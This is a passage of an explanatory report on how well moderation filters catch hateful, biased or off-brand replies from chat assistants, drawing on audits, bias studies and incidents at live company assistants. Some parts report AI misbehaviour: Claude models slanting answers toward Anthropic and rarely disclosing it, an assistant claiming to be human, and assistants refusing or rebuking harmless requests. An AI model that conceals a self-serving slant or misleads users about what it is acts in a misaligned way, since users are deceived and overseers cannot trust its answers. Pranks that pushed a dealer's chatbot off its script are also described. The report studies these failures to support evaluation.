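Most of the sentences follow a template that starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of about 55 hostile phrases. Some also end with one of 70 calls for exclusion or harm. This gives 958,500 hostile sentences, with the same phrases used for every group. The researchers added positive and neutral sentences to check for false alarms.

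On the hostile sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. On the hostile sentences about "woke people", it ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's service to 0.943 for Mistral's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2.

Different scores from two services do not always mean different verdicts, because each service has its own scale. OpenAI's service appeared to flag a sentence at scores above about 0.40 and Mistral's at scores above 0.629. Perspective returned no verdict, so an operator would have to choose a threshold for it.

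Some differences between the services are too large to be explained by their scoring scales. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave an average score of 0.03. At the thresholds Fasching and Lelkes inferred, Mistral's service would flag these sentences and OpenAI's would pass nearly all of them. The systems also disagreed about sentences that use a slur for Black people but say something positive about them. Claude's average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142.

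If every text has one correct verdict, the number of disagreements between two filters sets a minimum for their combined errors. If two filters disagree on 30 of 100 texts, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 30. Together they make at least 30 errors, so at least one filter makes 15 or more. The calculation doesn't show which filter that is, and both filters could be wrong on texts where they agree.

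Without an agreed rule, it is unclear what counts as an error. Fasching and Lelkes discuss the high scores for praise of the Klan under false positives, but many operators would want to block such praise. Similarly, hostile sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822 across all the systems, while those about interest groups averaged 0.500. A filter that follows the usual definition of hate speech should treat the two differently, because sexual orientation is a protected characteristic and enthusiasm for animal rights normally isn't.

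Some of the disagreement might disappear if every system received the same rule. The researchers deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see what each would treat as hateful by default. These models were also inconsistent across groups. The score at which Claude or GPT-4o began to call a sentence hateful depended on the group, and was close to zero for some slurs. An operator can reduce a model's reliance on its own standards by writing a detailed policy, but none of the moderation services in the study lets operators supply one.

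The comparison still shows operators that replacing one service with another can change which customers get blocked, even if the two have similar average accuracy and the operator's rules stay the same.

### What has happened to the audited services

Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, the month before the five-service audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old classifiers worked only in English and came with a built-in list of terms, while the replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, covers more languages and uses language and vision models instead. The old service's miss rate of 63.9% therefore cannot be attributed to the new one. Kang and colleagues tested the new service, with poor results, but against the rules of platforms and employers rather than on ToxiGen.

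Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

OpenAI has replaced the classifier that the auditors tested. The current one's name includes the date 26 September 2024, five weeks after the last experiment ended. Fasching and Lelkes used this newer family, so their results for OpenAI are closer to what an operator gets today.

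Amazon still offers its toxicity check, which AWS's *DetectToxicContent* documents as a working feature of Amazon Comprehend, the company's text-analysis service. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists three other features as closed to new customers, including one that classified the safety of users' prompts, for which it recommends Bedrock Guardrails instead. Neither document shows whether the model behind the toxicity check has changed since 2024. The status of Google's service is less clear. The audit recorded it as running on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023.

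A moderation service can change its model while keeping the same name. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers ran RealToxicityPrompts through a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. Auditors who use the "latest" setting of OpenAI's service face a similar risk, because the company can change which model that setting uses.

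Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare future filters with these scores after the service closes. But researchers will no longer be able to test how changing one word in a sentence affects Perspective's score.

### Audits from 2026

No audit published in 2026 appears to have repeated the five-service test on the current products. The closest, Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), is much narrower. It tested Perspective and OpenAI's current service, along with three open filter models and four general-purpose models, on 300 social-media posts. Each post contains one of three slurs, one racist, one homophobic and one sexist. At least five people from the affected community had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to the group, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed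 use.

Agreement with the community's judgement was poor, with kappa values between −0.10 and 0.30, and was worst for the racist slur. The comparison is harsh on some systems. WildGuard, for example, was scored as misjudging every reclaimed post, but it was built to recognise harmful requests to an assistant, and none of the posts is a request.

The results for OpenAI's service also need care because Chance and Chang describe it as returning scores, but elsewhere analyse labels and explanations that it supposedly wrote in words. OpenAI documents only scores and yes-or-no flags, so the scores are the safer evidence. Many reclaimed posts got raised scores for hate or harassment, while many insulting posts with the sexist slur got scores close to zero. So the two errors found in 2024 seem to persist in the newer classifier, at least on this small set of difficult posts.

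A better classifier could reduce these errors but not remove them, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another, and a service that receives only the post has no information about the speaker. A filter that receives only the assistant's reply has a similar limit, since it lacks the user's question.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which used tweets in several languages, found that fully automated moderation would, in every language, either remove large amounts of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of the hate. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group. When hate is rare, balanced test sets understate the effect of mistaking offensive tweets for hate.

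### From social-media posts to assistants' replies

Assistants' replies are usually polite, grammatical and longer than a social media post, and they seldom contain slurs. The results for open abuse in Civil Comments and HateXplain are therefore a weak guide to what an output filter will miss. ToxiGen is a closer match for any hateful generalisations an assistant might produce, because a language model wrote most of its statements and the hateful ones mostly avoid open insults.

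The miss rates may still not carry over to assistant replies. ToxiGen's statements are hateful by design and stand alone, while an assistant might put one mild stereotype in an otherwise helpful answer. The audits did not test whether the surrounding text makes the stereotype easier to recognise, by supplying context, or harder, by lowering the score of the whole reply.

Length causes a more definite problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. That is roughly 85 words, so an insult in the second paragraph of a reply would not have affected the score. At the time of the 2024 audit, OpenAI advised users of its service to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy. An operator who does this must decide whether one flagged piece should block the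 whole reply.

Three of these types of false alarm probably also occur with chat assistants. An assistant that explains Ramadan, summarises a discrimination case or answers a question about same-sex adoption has to name groups and describe prejudice. It also produces counter-speech whenever it repeats a stereotype to reject it. Reclaimed slurs matter less, because an assistant belongs to none of the groups that reclaim them and has little reason to use them. They can still appear when a user asks it to translate a song or edit a memoir.

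A little direct evidence on machine-written text comes from Mahomed and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT models write 3,309 synopses for 100 popular American television programmes. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them. Television plots contain far more violence than a bank's customer service chats, so the proportion would be lower for most operators. The experiment still shows that innocent requests can lead to flagged replies without any slur or hostile user.

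Researchers have also used these services to measure the toxicity of language models, which can hide what the services miss. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, mostly by labeling their output. In 2024, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. A model that expressed prejudice in similarly polite language could have scored well on Perspective, and its output could then have passed a filter with the same weakness.

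## Experiments on whether filters detect bias

Bias in a chat assistant's replies can take three forms, and filters detect some better than others. A filter can recognise an openly prejudiced statement, such as "Older people can't learn new software", from its wording. An assumed stereotype shapes a reply without being stated, as when an assistant writes a story about a hospital and makes the surgeon a man and the nurse a woman. A group disparity, such as different advice for men and women, shows only when someone compares many replies.

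Only some of the experiments on bias tested filters. Others tested the assistants alone, but they still show what kind of reply a filter would have to catch.

### Logic puzzles with stereotyped answers

A male surgeon in a story may reflect a stereotype or chance. A logic puzzle reduces this doubt because it has only one correct solution. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) used such puzzles to look for stereotyped assumptions about men and women.

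In a simplified example, one of Alice and Ben is a doctor and the other is a nurse, and one takes the metro while the other takes a commuter train. The clues are that Ben takes the commuter train and the doctor takes the metro, so Alice must be the doctor. If the second clue is instead that the nurse takes the metro, Alice must be the nurse. Both versions need the same reasoning, so if a model solves the puzzle more often when Alice is the nurse, the difference must come from the pairing of names and jobs.

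The researchers made 504 puzzles in each of four sizes. Each puzzle had one version that fitted a gender stereotype, one that contradicted it and a neutral one about "Person A" and "Person B". On the smallest puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B fully solved 67% of those that fitted the stereotype, 56% of the neutral ones and 41% of those that contradicted it. All the models tested did better when the solution fitted the stereotype. Telling Meta's Llama 3.1 70B not to discriminate did not reliably narrow the gap, but asking it to reason step by step cut the gap by 56% on average.

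The evidence of bias is the difference in error rates over hundreds of puzzles. A single wrong solution doesn't reveal a stereotype, because a puzzle with two people and two jobs has only one wrong answer, so a careless mistake about Alice the doctor looks the same as a prejudiced one.

Jahara and colleagues then tested a filter, Llama Guard 4. They gave it the clues and the Llama model's solutions to the larger, four-person puzzles and told it to look for implicit bias. It flagged at most two solutions in each batch of 504. Across all versions, both puzzle sizes and both ways of prompting the Llama model, it flagged 9 of 6,048.

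All nine flagged puzzles involved health conditions, and Llama Guard labelled them as defamation. Its rules reserve that category for false and damaging claims about a real, living person, but the people in the puzzles are invented. The filter therefore did not identify even these nine as stereotypes.

The result does not show what share of stereotyped solutions the filter missed, because the 6,048 solutions include fair ones and the paper does not count the stereotyped ones. Five of the nine flags were on puzzles whose correct solution fits the stereotype. But the solutions did contain many errors. Without step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model fully solved at most 6% of the four-person puzzles in any version, and its errors followed stereotypes more often than they contradicted them.

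The filter would have had to solve the puzzle itself to spot such an error, because the sentence "Ben is the doctor" is harmless and may be correct. Even then, it would have detected only a wrong answer, which can have causes other than a stereotype.

Everyday questions can raise the same problem. In *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, Wagh and Srivastava (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions about short stories that often lack the information needed to answer them. In one, Taylor and Morgan are late for a board meeting. When asked which of them was the secretary, the model should answer that there is no way to tell.

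GPT-4o correctly declined to guess 95% of the time when stories of this kind stated the characters' race or ethnicity, but 84% of the time when only names and clothing hinted at it, so unsupported guesses roughly tripled. However, overall accuracy on questions about religion rose slightly when the stories only implied the characters' religion. Some of the rewritten stories added details, such as a work uniform, that could make a guess seem more reasonable.

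The study did not test a filter, but it shows how little evidence a filter that reads only the reply would have, since the whole reply might be "Morgan". A filter that also read the question could in principle detect that the story does not support the answer, which makes this kind of stereotype easier to catch than a group disparity.

### Sentences that researchers labelled as biased

In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find bias in the text itself. They combined twelve existing test sets, totalling 46,781 texts. The sets cover both open prejudice and assumed stereotypes, but none measures disparities between groups.

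The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama Guard 3 and two other models. Llama 3.1 70B is a general-purpose model, and DeBERTa is a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on other texts from the same twelve sets.

| Test set | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful and offensive posts | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written hateful statements | 84.1 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
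| StereoSet | Stereotypes, often about one person | 35.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| BBQ | Short stories with a conclusion about a person | 16.8 | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| WinoBias, part 1 | Gender and occupation | 0.8 | 41.6 | 91.8 |
| WinoBias, part 2 | Gender and occupation | 0.8 | 49.6 | 99.0 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |

Llama Guard did as well as the others on hateful text but found almost none of the stereotypes about gender and occupation. Its F1 on BEC-Pro was zero, so it caught none of the biased sentences in that set.

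The researchers gave both Llama models a written policy that explicitly covers stereotypes about gender and professions, along with ten labelled examples chosen for their similarity to each text. Even with these instructions, Llama Guard could not apply the policy to BEC-Pro, while Llama 3.1 could. This is probably because Llama Guard's training had tied it to a fixed set of hazards. An operator who adds "also block stereotypes" to such a filter's instructions should therefore check whether the addition has any effect.

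Three of the twelve sets contain only biased texts. A filter can't raise a false alarm on them, so its precision is 100% and its recall is F1 ÷ (2 − F1). By this formula, Llama Guard missed 32% of the texts in ImplicitHate, 33% of those in SBIC and 66% of those in CrowS-Pairs, a set of stereotypes.

A model that missed few biased texts was not always useful, because it could also flag many unbiased ones. Over all the sets, Llama 3.1 missed only 5% of the biased texts but flagged 56% of the unbiased ones. DeBERTa also missed 5% and wrongly flagged 23%, while Llama Guard missed 36% and wrongly flagged 19%. These rates imply that about 74% of the test texts were biased, so flagging every text would have given an F1 of 85, compared with Llama Guard's 75.

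DeBERTa's perfect score on BEC-Pro is weak evidence that it understands prejudice. Under the researchers' policy, a pairing of gender and occupation is biased if it matches a common stereotype and acceptable if it reverses one, so "She is a nurse" would be biased and "He is a nurse" would not. A program could apply that rule with just a list of occupations and the gender usually associated with each. Majumdar and colleagues removed test texts that closely resembled training texts, but a model could still learn the rule from the rest. On StereoSet, where the stereotypes are more varied, DeBERTa scored only 77.

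Part of the gap between Llama Guard and DeBERTa therefore comes from what their developers trained them to find, and more training could close that part. But training on labelled sentences can't help when a biased reply and a fair one use the same wording, as with "Ben is the doctor" in the puzzle.

Filters are also weak at detecting bias against two groups at once. DeBERTa's miss rate for texts about both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 28 percentage points from its rate for texts about only one of the two. For RoBERTa-large, another small model trained in the same way, the gap was 44 points.

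### A pooled score and an undocumented check

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, conclude that filter models struggle with implicit hate and with gender and racial bias. They combined ten collections of human-labelled text and compared four filters. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.77, Llama Guard 0.74 and Google's ShieldGemma 0.61 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text. Their own model, SafePhi, scored 0.89 after training on the same collections.

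These numbers are weak evidence about gender or racial bias, because the tables give no separate score for either. A filter's score also depends on much more than how well it detects prejudice, because the collections include tweets about protests, which count as unsafe if they describe the use of force, and nearly 49,000 Reddit comments that all count as safe.

The printed examples show more about what the filters miss. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both passed a tweet whose writer distrusts women who commentate on American football. OpenAI's service flagged a tweet whose writer is surprised to see a woman park well, but Llama Guard passed it. Both tweets express prejudice fairly openly, so the misses are not limited to unstated stereotypes. But the researchers chose the examples to show difficult cases, so the examples don't indicate how often such misses happen.

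SafePhi also shows that a trained classifier can lose its lead on unfamiliar text. On hateful tweets from TweetEval, a separate test set, it scored 0.53, behind Llama Guard at 0.66 and OpenAI's service at 0.65. DeBERTa's high scores could also drop on replies from a live assistant, which may be very different from the sentences it was trained on.

Operators can also install a filter made specifically for bias, such as Bias Check in the Guardrails AI catalogue. Its catalogue entry has a one-sentence description, lists it under "brand risk" and says it needs a machine-learning model. The entry does not define bias or give an accuracy figure.

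A buyer therefore can't tell from the catalogue whether Bias Check would flag "She is a nurse" or only open insults. An operator could learn more by running it on a few hundred of the assistant's replies, including pairs that differ only in the gender of the person described.

### Changing the user's name, dialect or stated identity

A filter that reads one reply at a time cannot detect differences in how an assistant treats groups of users, so researchers send the assistant the same request many times and change only a sign of who the user is, such as a name. The audits of moderation services used word-swap tests to measure bias in the filters' own decisions rather than in an assistant's replies.

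*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (OpenAI, 2024) applied the method to ChatGPT by comparing replies to users with different names. A name is a realistic signal, since many assistants receive it from the user's account or from a letter the user wants to improve. But it is ambiguous, because people of different backgrounds share names.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effect of stating an identity with that of writing in a dialect. They asked two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia-based sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions of the request, the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. The other versions gave no identity and were written in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English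 or standard American English. The models produced more than 24,000 replies.

Gemma failed to complete the task more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white, by 7.5 percentage points after adjustment for the difficulty of each sentence. Users who said they were Singaporean got 1.8 points fewer refusals than white users. When dialect was the only signal, the gap between African American and standard English was 0.6 points. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from one model.

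A filter would classify most of these refusals as harmless. Of the 1,743 the researchers counted, only 38 were explicit refusals on grounds of policy. The other 98% were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to users who said they were Black, all of them polite and free of stereotypes.

Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety mechanisms that react to explicit mentions of identity. They may be right, but a request for the full prompt could also mean that the model did not recognise an unfinished sentence as its task. The comparison between Black and white users is sound under either explanation, because their requests differed by a single word. Comparing stated identity with dialect is less reliable, since those requests differed in several other ways, including the mention of a job.

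The researchers also used a classifier to score how negatively the replies portrayed their subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to Singapore English scored 0.016 higher than replies to standard English, and replies to African American English scored 0.006 higher. Users who said they were Singaporean or Black got slightly less negative replies than white users did. Differences this small are impossible to notice in one conversation, and it is unclear how much they would matter to a user.

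Each dialect appeared in only one short instruction, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model and checked against linguistic descriptions. The results may therefore depend on that one instruction as much as on the dialect. A stronger test would use many requests written by native speakers.

A filter is the wrong tool here because there is no reason for it to block good wishes, even when only one of two users receives them. In one printed example, a model was asked about anarchism in Algeria. It gave a normal answer to the man who said he was Black, offered to elaborate and added "Good luck with your sales work." The printed reply to the white man, who had mentioned the same job, ended after the answer.

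### Answers that favour a company

An assistant can also treat companies differently without naming any of them in its reply. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for information that should not depend on the models' preferences, then varied a detail that might trigger one. The resulting slant, like a disparity between groups, appears only when many answers are compared.

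In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user mentioned Anthropic than when the user mentioned another company. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such preference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

The company could be relevant if the model took this question as a request for advice on that particular investment. The researchers therefore ran another test, in which the user quotes a tweet that criticises language models and tags an AI company. The user asks whether any company will reach human-level AI with such models, so the tag should make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

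In a third test, a user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but apparently duller one elsewhere, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. All the Claude models tested described the research as more supportive of moving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

No single answer can be shown to be slanted, so Betley and colleagues estimate the share of slanted answers from the totals. Suppose forecasts below some figure favour the model's maker, and 50% fall below it when the user mentions another company, but 70% do when the user mentions the maker. If *b* is the share of favourable answers in the first case and *f* the share in the second, the estimate is (*f* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*), which here is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. This is higher than the 20-point difference because half of the slanted answers would have been favourable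 anyway.

The researchers then checked whether the models disclosed this bias. They looked mainly at the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or at a summary where the full version was unavailable. On the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. On the tweet, it usually mentioned no bias. On the job offer, most models never mentioned bias, although Claude Fable 5 often noted a possible conflict when the offer came from Anthropic.

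Users may learn even less than this suggests, because the final answers often disclosed less than the reasoning did. The estimates of concealment are also minimums, because they are based on the assumption that the slanted answers are the ones with the most candid reasoning.

The study does not show that Claude is generally more biased than its rivals. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which makes those models more likely to do badly, and they describe many of the effects as small. A model with no preference for its maker would pass these tests even if other preferences affected its answers.

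A competitor-name filter would not detect the slant. The answer to the investment question can be a bare number, such as "about 30%", with no company name to filter. If the answer does name a company, removing the name leaves the number unchanged. The filter's list is also unlikely to include the company that benefits from the slant. A bank's list contains other banks, but if the bank's assistant runs on Claude, the slant benefits Anthropic, which is a supplier rather than a competitor.

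A filter model that was also given the question would do little better, since 30% and 40% are both defensible forecasts. To detect bias, the operator would have to ask the same question many times with different company names and compare the average forecasts.

The study also gives operators a reason for caution if they use one language model to grade another's replies. AI coding agents scored texts that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. All the agents gave higher scores to texts attributed to more capable models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, also preferred texts labelled as Claude's to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. An output filter normally doesn't need to know which model wrote a reply, so leaving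 that information out is a simple precaution.

### When a miss is a dispute about the definition

Subtle bias has no agreed definition, so what one researcher counts as a miss may be a correct decision to another. For example, the policy in the benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues lists "The woman is cooking" as an example of bias and "The woman is physically strong" as acceptable. Many people would see nothing wrong with either sentence.

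One text from BBQ describes a Muslim man who comes to a party to pick up drunk women, and it concludes that he was the one likely to have harassed a woman. The label is "biased", although the conclusion follows from the story. A StereoSet text about a Hispanic professor who came to the country illegally is also labeled "biased", but it could be true of one man. Two of the source datasets also categorize bias against Arabs differently, StereoSet under race and RedditBias under religion, so the researchers had to choose one.

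For some operators, Llama Guard's score of zero on BEC-Pro would be better than DeBERTa's perfect score. If a hospital's filter strictly blocked sentences that link a person's gender to a profession, its assistant could not tell a patient "Your nurse is Maria, and she will call you tomorrow".

The objection doesn't apply to every miss, however. Llama Guard missed two-thirds of CrowS-Pairs, which includes explicit generalisations, such as a claim that Black people typically don't feel fear. Few operators would want their assistant to write such a sentence, whatever they think of the nurse example.

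Puzzles and swap tests avoid part of the dispute because nobody has to decide whether a sentence is offensive. A puzzle has a correct solution, and a difference in refusal rates can be measured by counting. People can still disagree about whether a difference is unfair. For example, medical advice should sometimes depend on a patient's sex, and a user who mentions living in Singapore may want local information. But it is hard to think of a reason why a man's race should affect whether an assistant finishes a sentence about anarchism.

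An operator can check whether a filter detects bias in its own assistant's replies by writing down what counts as bias and having several people label a sample of real replies under that rule. If they mostly agree, the filter's misses on the sample are real errors. If they often disagree, the operator needs to refine the rule before calculating a useful miss rate.

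## Records from live assistants

Records from live assistants show what real customers received, but they seldom show how often a filter failed. They consist of press reports, operators' statements, a few published designs and, rarely, figures from usage logs. A press report usually begins with a screenshot one customer posted. If the screenshot is genuine, the assistant sent the reply shown, but outsiders can't tell how many other conversations went well or whether an output filter was running. The operator's logs could show both, but operators seldom publish them, or even the number of replies their filters stopped.

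The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. People share examples of a chatbot swearing because they are funny. A customer who receives a mild stereotype may not notice it, and one whose harmless question gets no answer will probably phone the company rather than publicize the failure. Press reports therefore contain many crude failures, which filters catch best, and few subtle ones.

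### DPD's swearing assistant

In January 2024, the support assistant of the parcel firm DPD swore at a customer and told him that "DPD is the worst delivery firm in the world". The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that the assistant also criticised the company in a haiku. In the reply that Fortune (2024) printed, the assistant opened with "Fuck yeah!" and promised to be as helpful as possible, even if that meant swearing.

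DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day. It switched off the AI part of the chat and began updating it. In its statement, DPD did not mention an output filter or explain what the system update had changed. That update might have removed a filter, altered the system prompt or brought in a different model, so nobody outside DPD can tell whether a filter missed these replies or there was no filter.

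A word list would have caught the swearing. A classifier probably would have too, but the reply is friendly and insults nobody, so that depends on whether the classifier's categories include swearing itself. Llama Guard's, for example, do not.

The criticism of DPD is harder to catch because it contains no swear word and names no competitor. Adding "DPD" to a list of banned names would block a large share of useful replies, since the assistant often has to name the company it works for. A filter model with a written rule against disparaging DPD could recognise the criticism, but it might also block an admission that DPD had lost a parcel.

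The customer's post about one conversation drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many other conversations went wrong. DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and did not give the number of conversations.

### A Chevrolet dealer and rival makes

In December 2023, users posted conversations in which the assistant of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, recommended other makes. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* reports one in which the assistant appeared to recommend the Ford F-150. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) describes another in which it suggested a Tesla Model 3 and offered to help the customer contact Tesla's sales team.

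Both accounts rely on what users posted. In its reply, Fullpath, which supplied the assistant, denied nothing and said that people with time to spare can make any chatbot look silly.

Fullpath, which had built the assistant on ChatGPT, said that it had features to stop pranksters and had just added an update that identifies and bans them. It also shut down the assistant on that dealer's website, according to a Business Insider report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Banning users does not check the assistant's replies, and Fullpath mentioned no filter for rival makes in its statement. It is unclear whether the dealer had a rule against naming them.

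The company published a count, which is rare. It said its assistant had withstood more than 3,000 hacking attempts over one weekend and had never shared the dealership's data. This figure is not evidence about whether the assistant named rivals, because an assistant can keep its data secret and still recommend a Ford. The chief executive also claimed, according to Futurism, that most of the pranksters couldn't get the assistant to depart from its script. If there were 3,000 attempts, hundreds could have succeeded even if most failed.

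Fullpath also said that it serves tens of thousands of shoppers a day. If the number were 20,000 and the assistant recommended a rival to one shopper in 10,000, it would do so twice a day. Few of these cases would reach the press, because a shopper who gets a sensible suggestion has no reason to post it.

A filter that blocked the names "Ford" and "Tesla" would have caught both recommendations, but it would have missed a reply that said only "F-150". A toxicity classifier would have passed both because they were polite. However, a name list works poorly for a car dealer because it would also block answers about trade-ins and used cars of other makes.

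A reply that looks like a failure may be correct for some businesses. Reporters tried other car-sales chatbots for Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* and were told that a Land Rover Defender might be a good alternative. That is a normal suggestion from a dealer that sells both makes.

In its most famous reply, the Watsonville assistant agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. Filters for toxic language, competitor names and bias would not have blocked that reply.

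### A wrong setting and an old script

Two more recent incidents show that a strange reply can have causes other than a weak classifier. Chai, in *The Gap incident*, dates the first to December 2025, when the clothing retailer Gap's assistant answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that these topics were supposed to be off limits and that the assistant's supplier, Sierra, apologised to Gap.

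According to EMARKETER, Sierra said that its abuse detection had intercepted every attempt except the one at Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra has since corrected them. If misconfiguration was the cause, testing the accuracy of Sierra's classifiers would not have revealed the problem. Gap or Sierra could have found it by sending the live assistant a few questions on forbidden topics after each settings change. Sierra's claim to have caught all the other attempts is weaker evidence, because it can cover only attempts that Sierra noticed.

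The rule that failed at Gap was about which topics the assistant could discuss. An accurate answer about Nazi Germany is not toxic, so a filter for toxic language should let it through. Only a filter for off-topic replies would have helped.

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its assistant, Olive, claimed to be a real person and talked about its mother. Woolworths said an employee had written a number of replies about birthdays several years earlier, although Olive's remarks look like a language model's inventions (The Star, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, 2026). The company removed the employee's replies after the complaints.

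Such a script would never reach a filter that checks only what the model writes. Even a filter that checked every outgoing message would probably have let it through, because memories of a mother are neither toxic nor about a competitor.

### Virgin Money's rebuke

Virgin Money's assistant made the opposite error in January 2025, when it objected to a harmless question. David Birch, a financial technology commentator, had asked whether he could merge his two Virgin Money ISAs (tax-free savings accounts). The assistant told him not to "use words like that" and warned that it would otherwise end the chat.

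The obvious explanation is a word list that contained "virgin". *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the bank disputed this, saying there was "more at work than just single word exception" without explaining what. The assistant was one of the bank's older ones and, according to Hogg's source, used basic language processing. The bank apologised, confirmed that Birch could merge the accounts, and removed the assistant. Its newer assistant, Redi, did not make the same error when given the same request.

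The check acted on the customer's message, so this was a false alarm by an input filter. An output filter could not have corrected it, because it would have received only the rebuke. The rebuke contains no swear word, insult or competitor's name, so a word list, classifier or name list would pass it.

The bank could have found this error before any customer did by running its name, its product names and a few hundred routine questions through the filter. If the word "virgin" helped trigger the filter, exempting the phrase "Virgin Money" would probably have let Birch's question through.

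Most false alarms are less visible than this one. If the assistant had replied "Sorry, I can't help with that", Birch might have assumed that it didn't know the answer, and Hogg would have had nothing to report.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would stop partway through an answer, delete the text already on the screen and show an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Users see this when a check blocks a reply that has already started streaming.

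Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Outsiders can rarely separate a filter's effects from the model's own behaviour clearly, but these names caused no trouble in OpenAI's services for developers, which points to a filter in the ChatGPT application, outside the language model. Ars Technica describes the filter as hard-coded, meaning that a programmer had written the names into the software.

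The name filter was probably meant to prevent false accusations. ChatGPT had written that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed other people's misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suspects that the name filter began then and that OpenAI added other names after similar complaints. OpenAI did not answer the publication's questions about those names.

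OpenAI made two different statements about ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer". It first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later lifted the block and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. This suggests that software picked out the name, but OpenAI did not explain how or why.

The filter correctly blocked the strings on its list, but many people share a name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer. Named-entity recognition would not have helped, because it would only have labelled the pupil's name as a person's name. The filter would have needed to identify which David Mayer the reply was about.

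A name filter can harm even the person it is meant to protect. Blocking every reply that names Hood stops the false story about prison, but it also stops ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower. A filter model that checked for the specific false claim could allow the true account, though it would sometimes miss a reworded version of the false one. OpenAI's list would catch the false claim in any wording, as long as the reply spelled his name in the expected way.

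### GOV.UK Chat's numbered rules

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services using official guidance. Its developer, the Government Digital Service, has published much more about its filter than the companies above have about theirs.

The filter dates from 2024, when a red team (people who try to make a system misbehave) found problems that the developers did not expect better instructions to fix. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes the designs the developers considered. A separate model call for each rule would have been flexible and easy to inspect, but slow and expensive. A specially trained model might have been more accurate, but would have needed many examples. The developers, who had a deadline for a public pilot, chose a single call that checks an answer against all the rules at once. This was cheaper and did well in their tests, although they recognised that a long,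 complex prompt might cause errors.

The developers decided to watch false alarms particularly closely, because these would make the assistant less useful. They considered misses "acceptable in a closed pilot". Operators rarely state so frankly which error they prefer, and this preference would be harder to defend for a service open to everyone.

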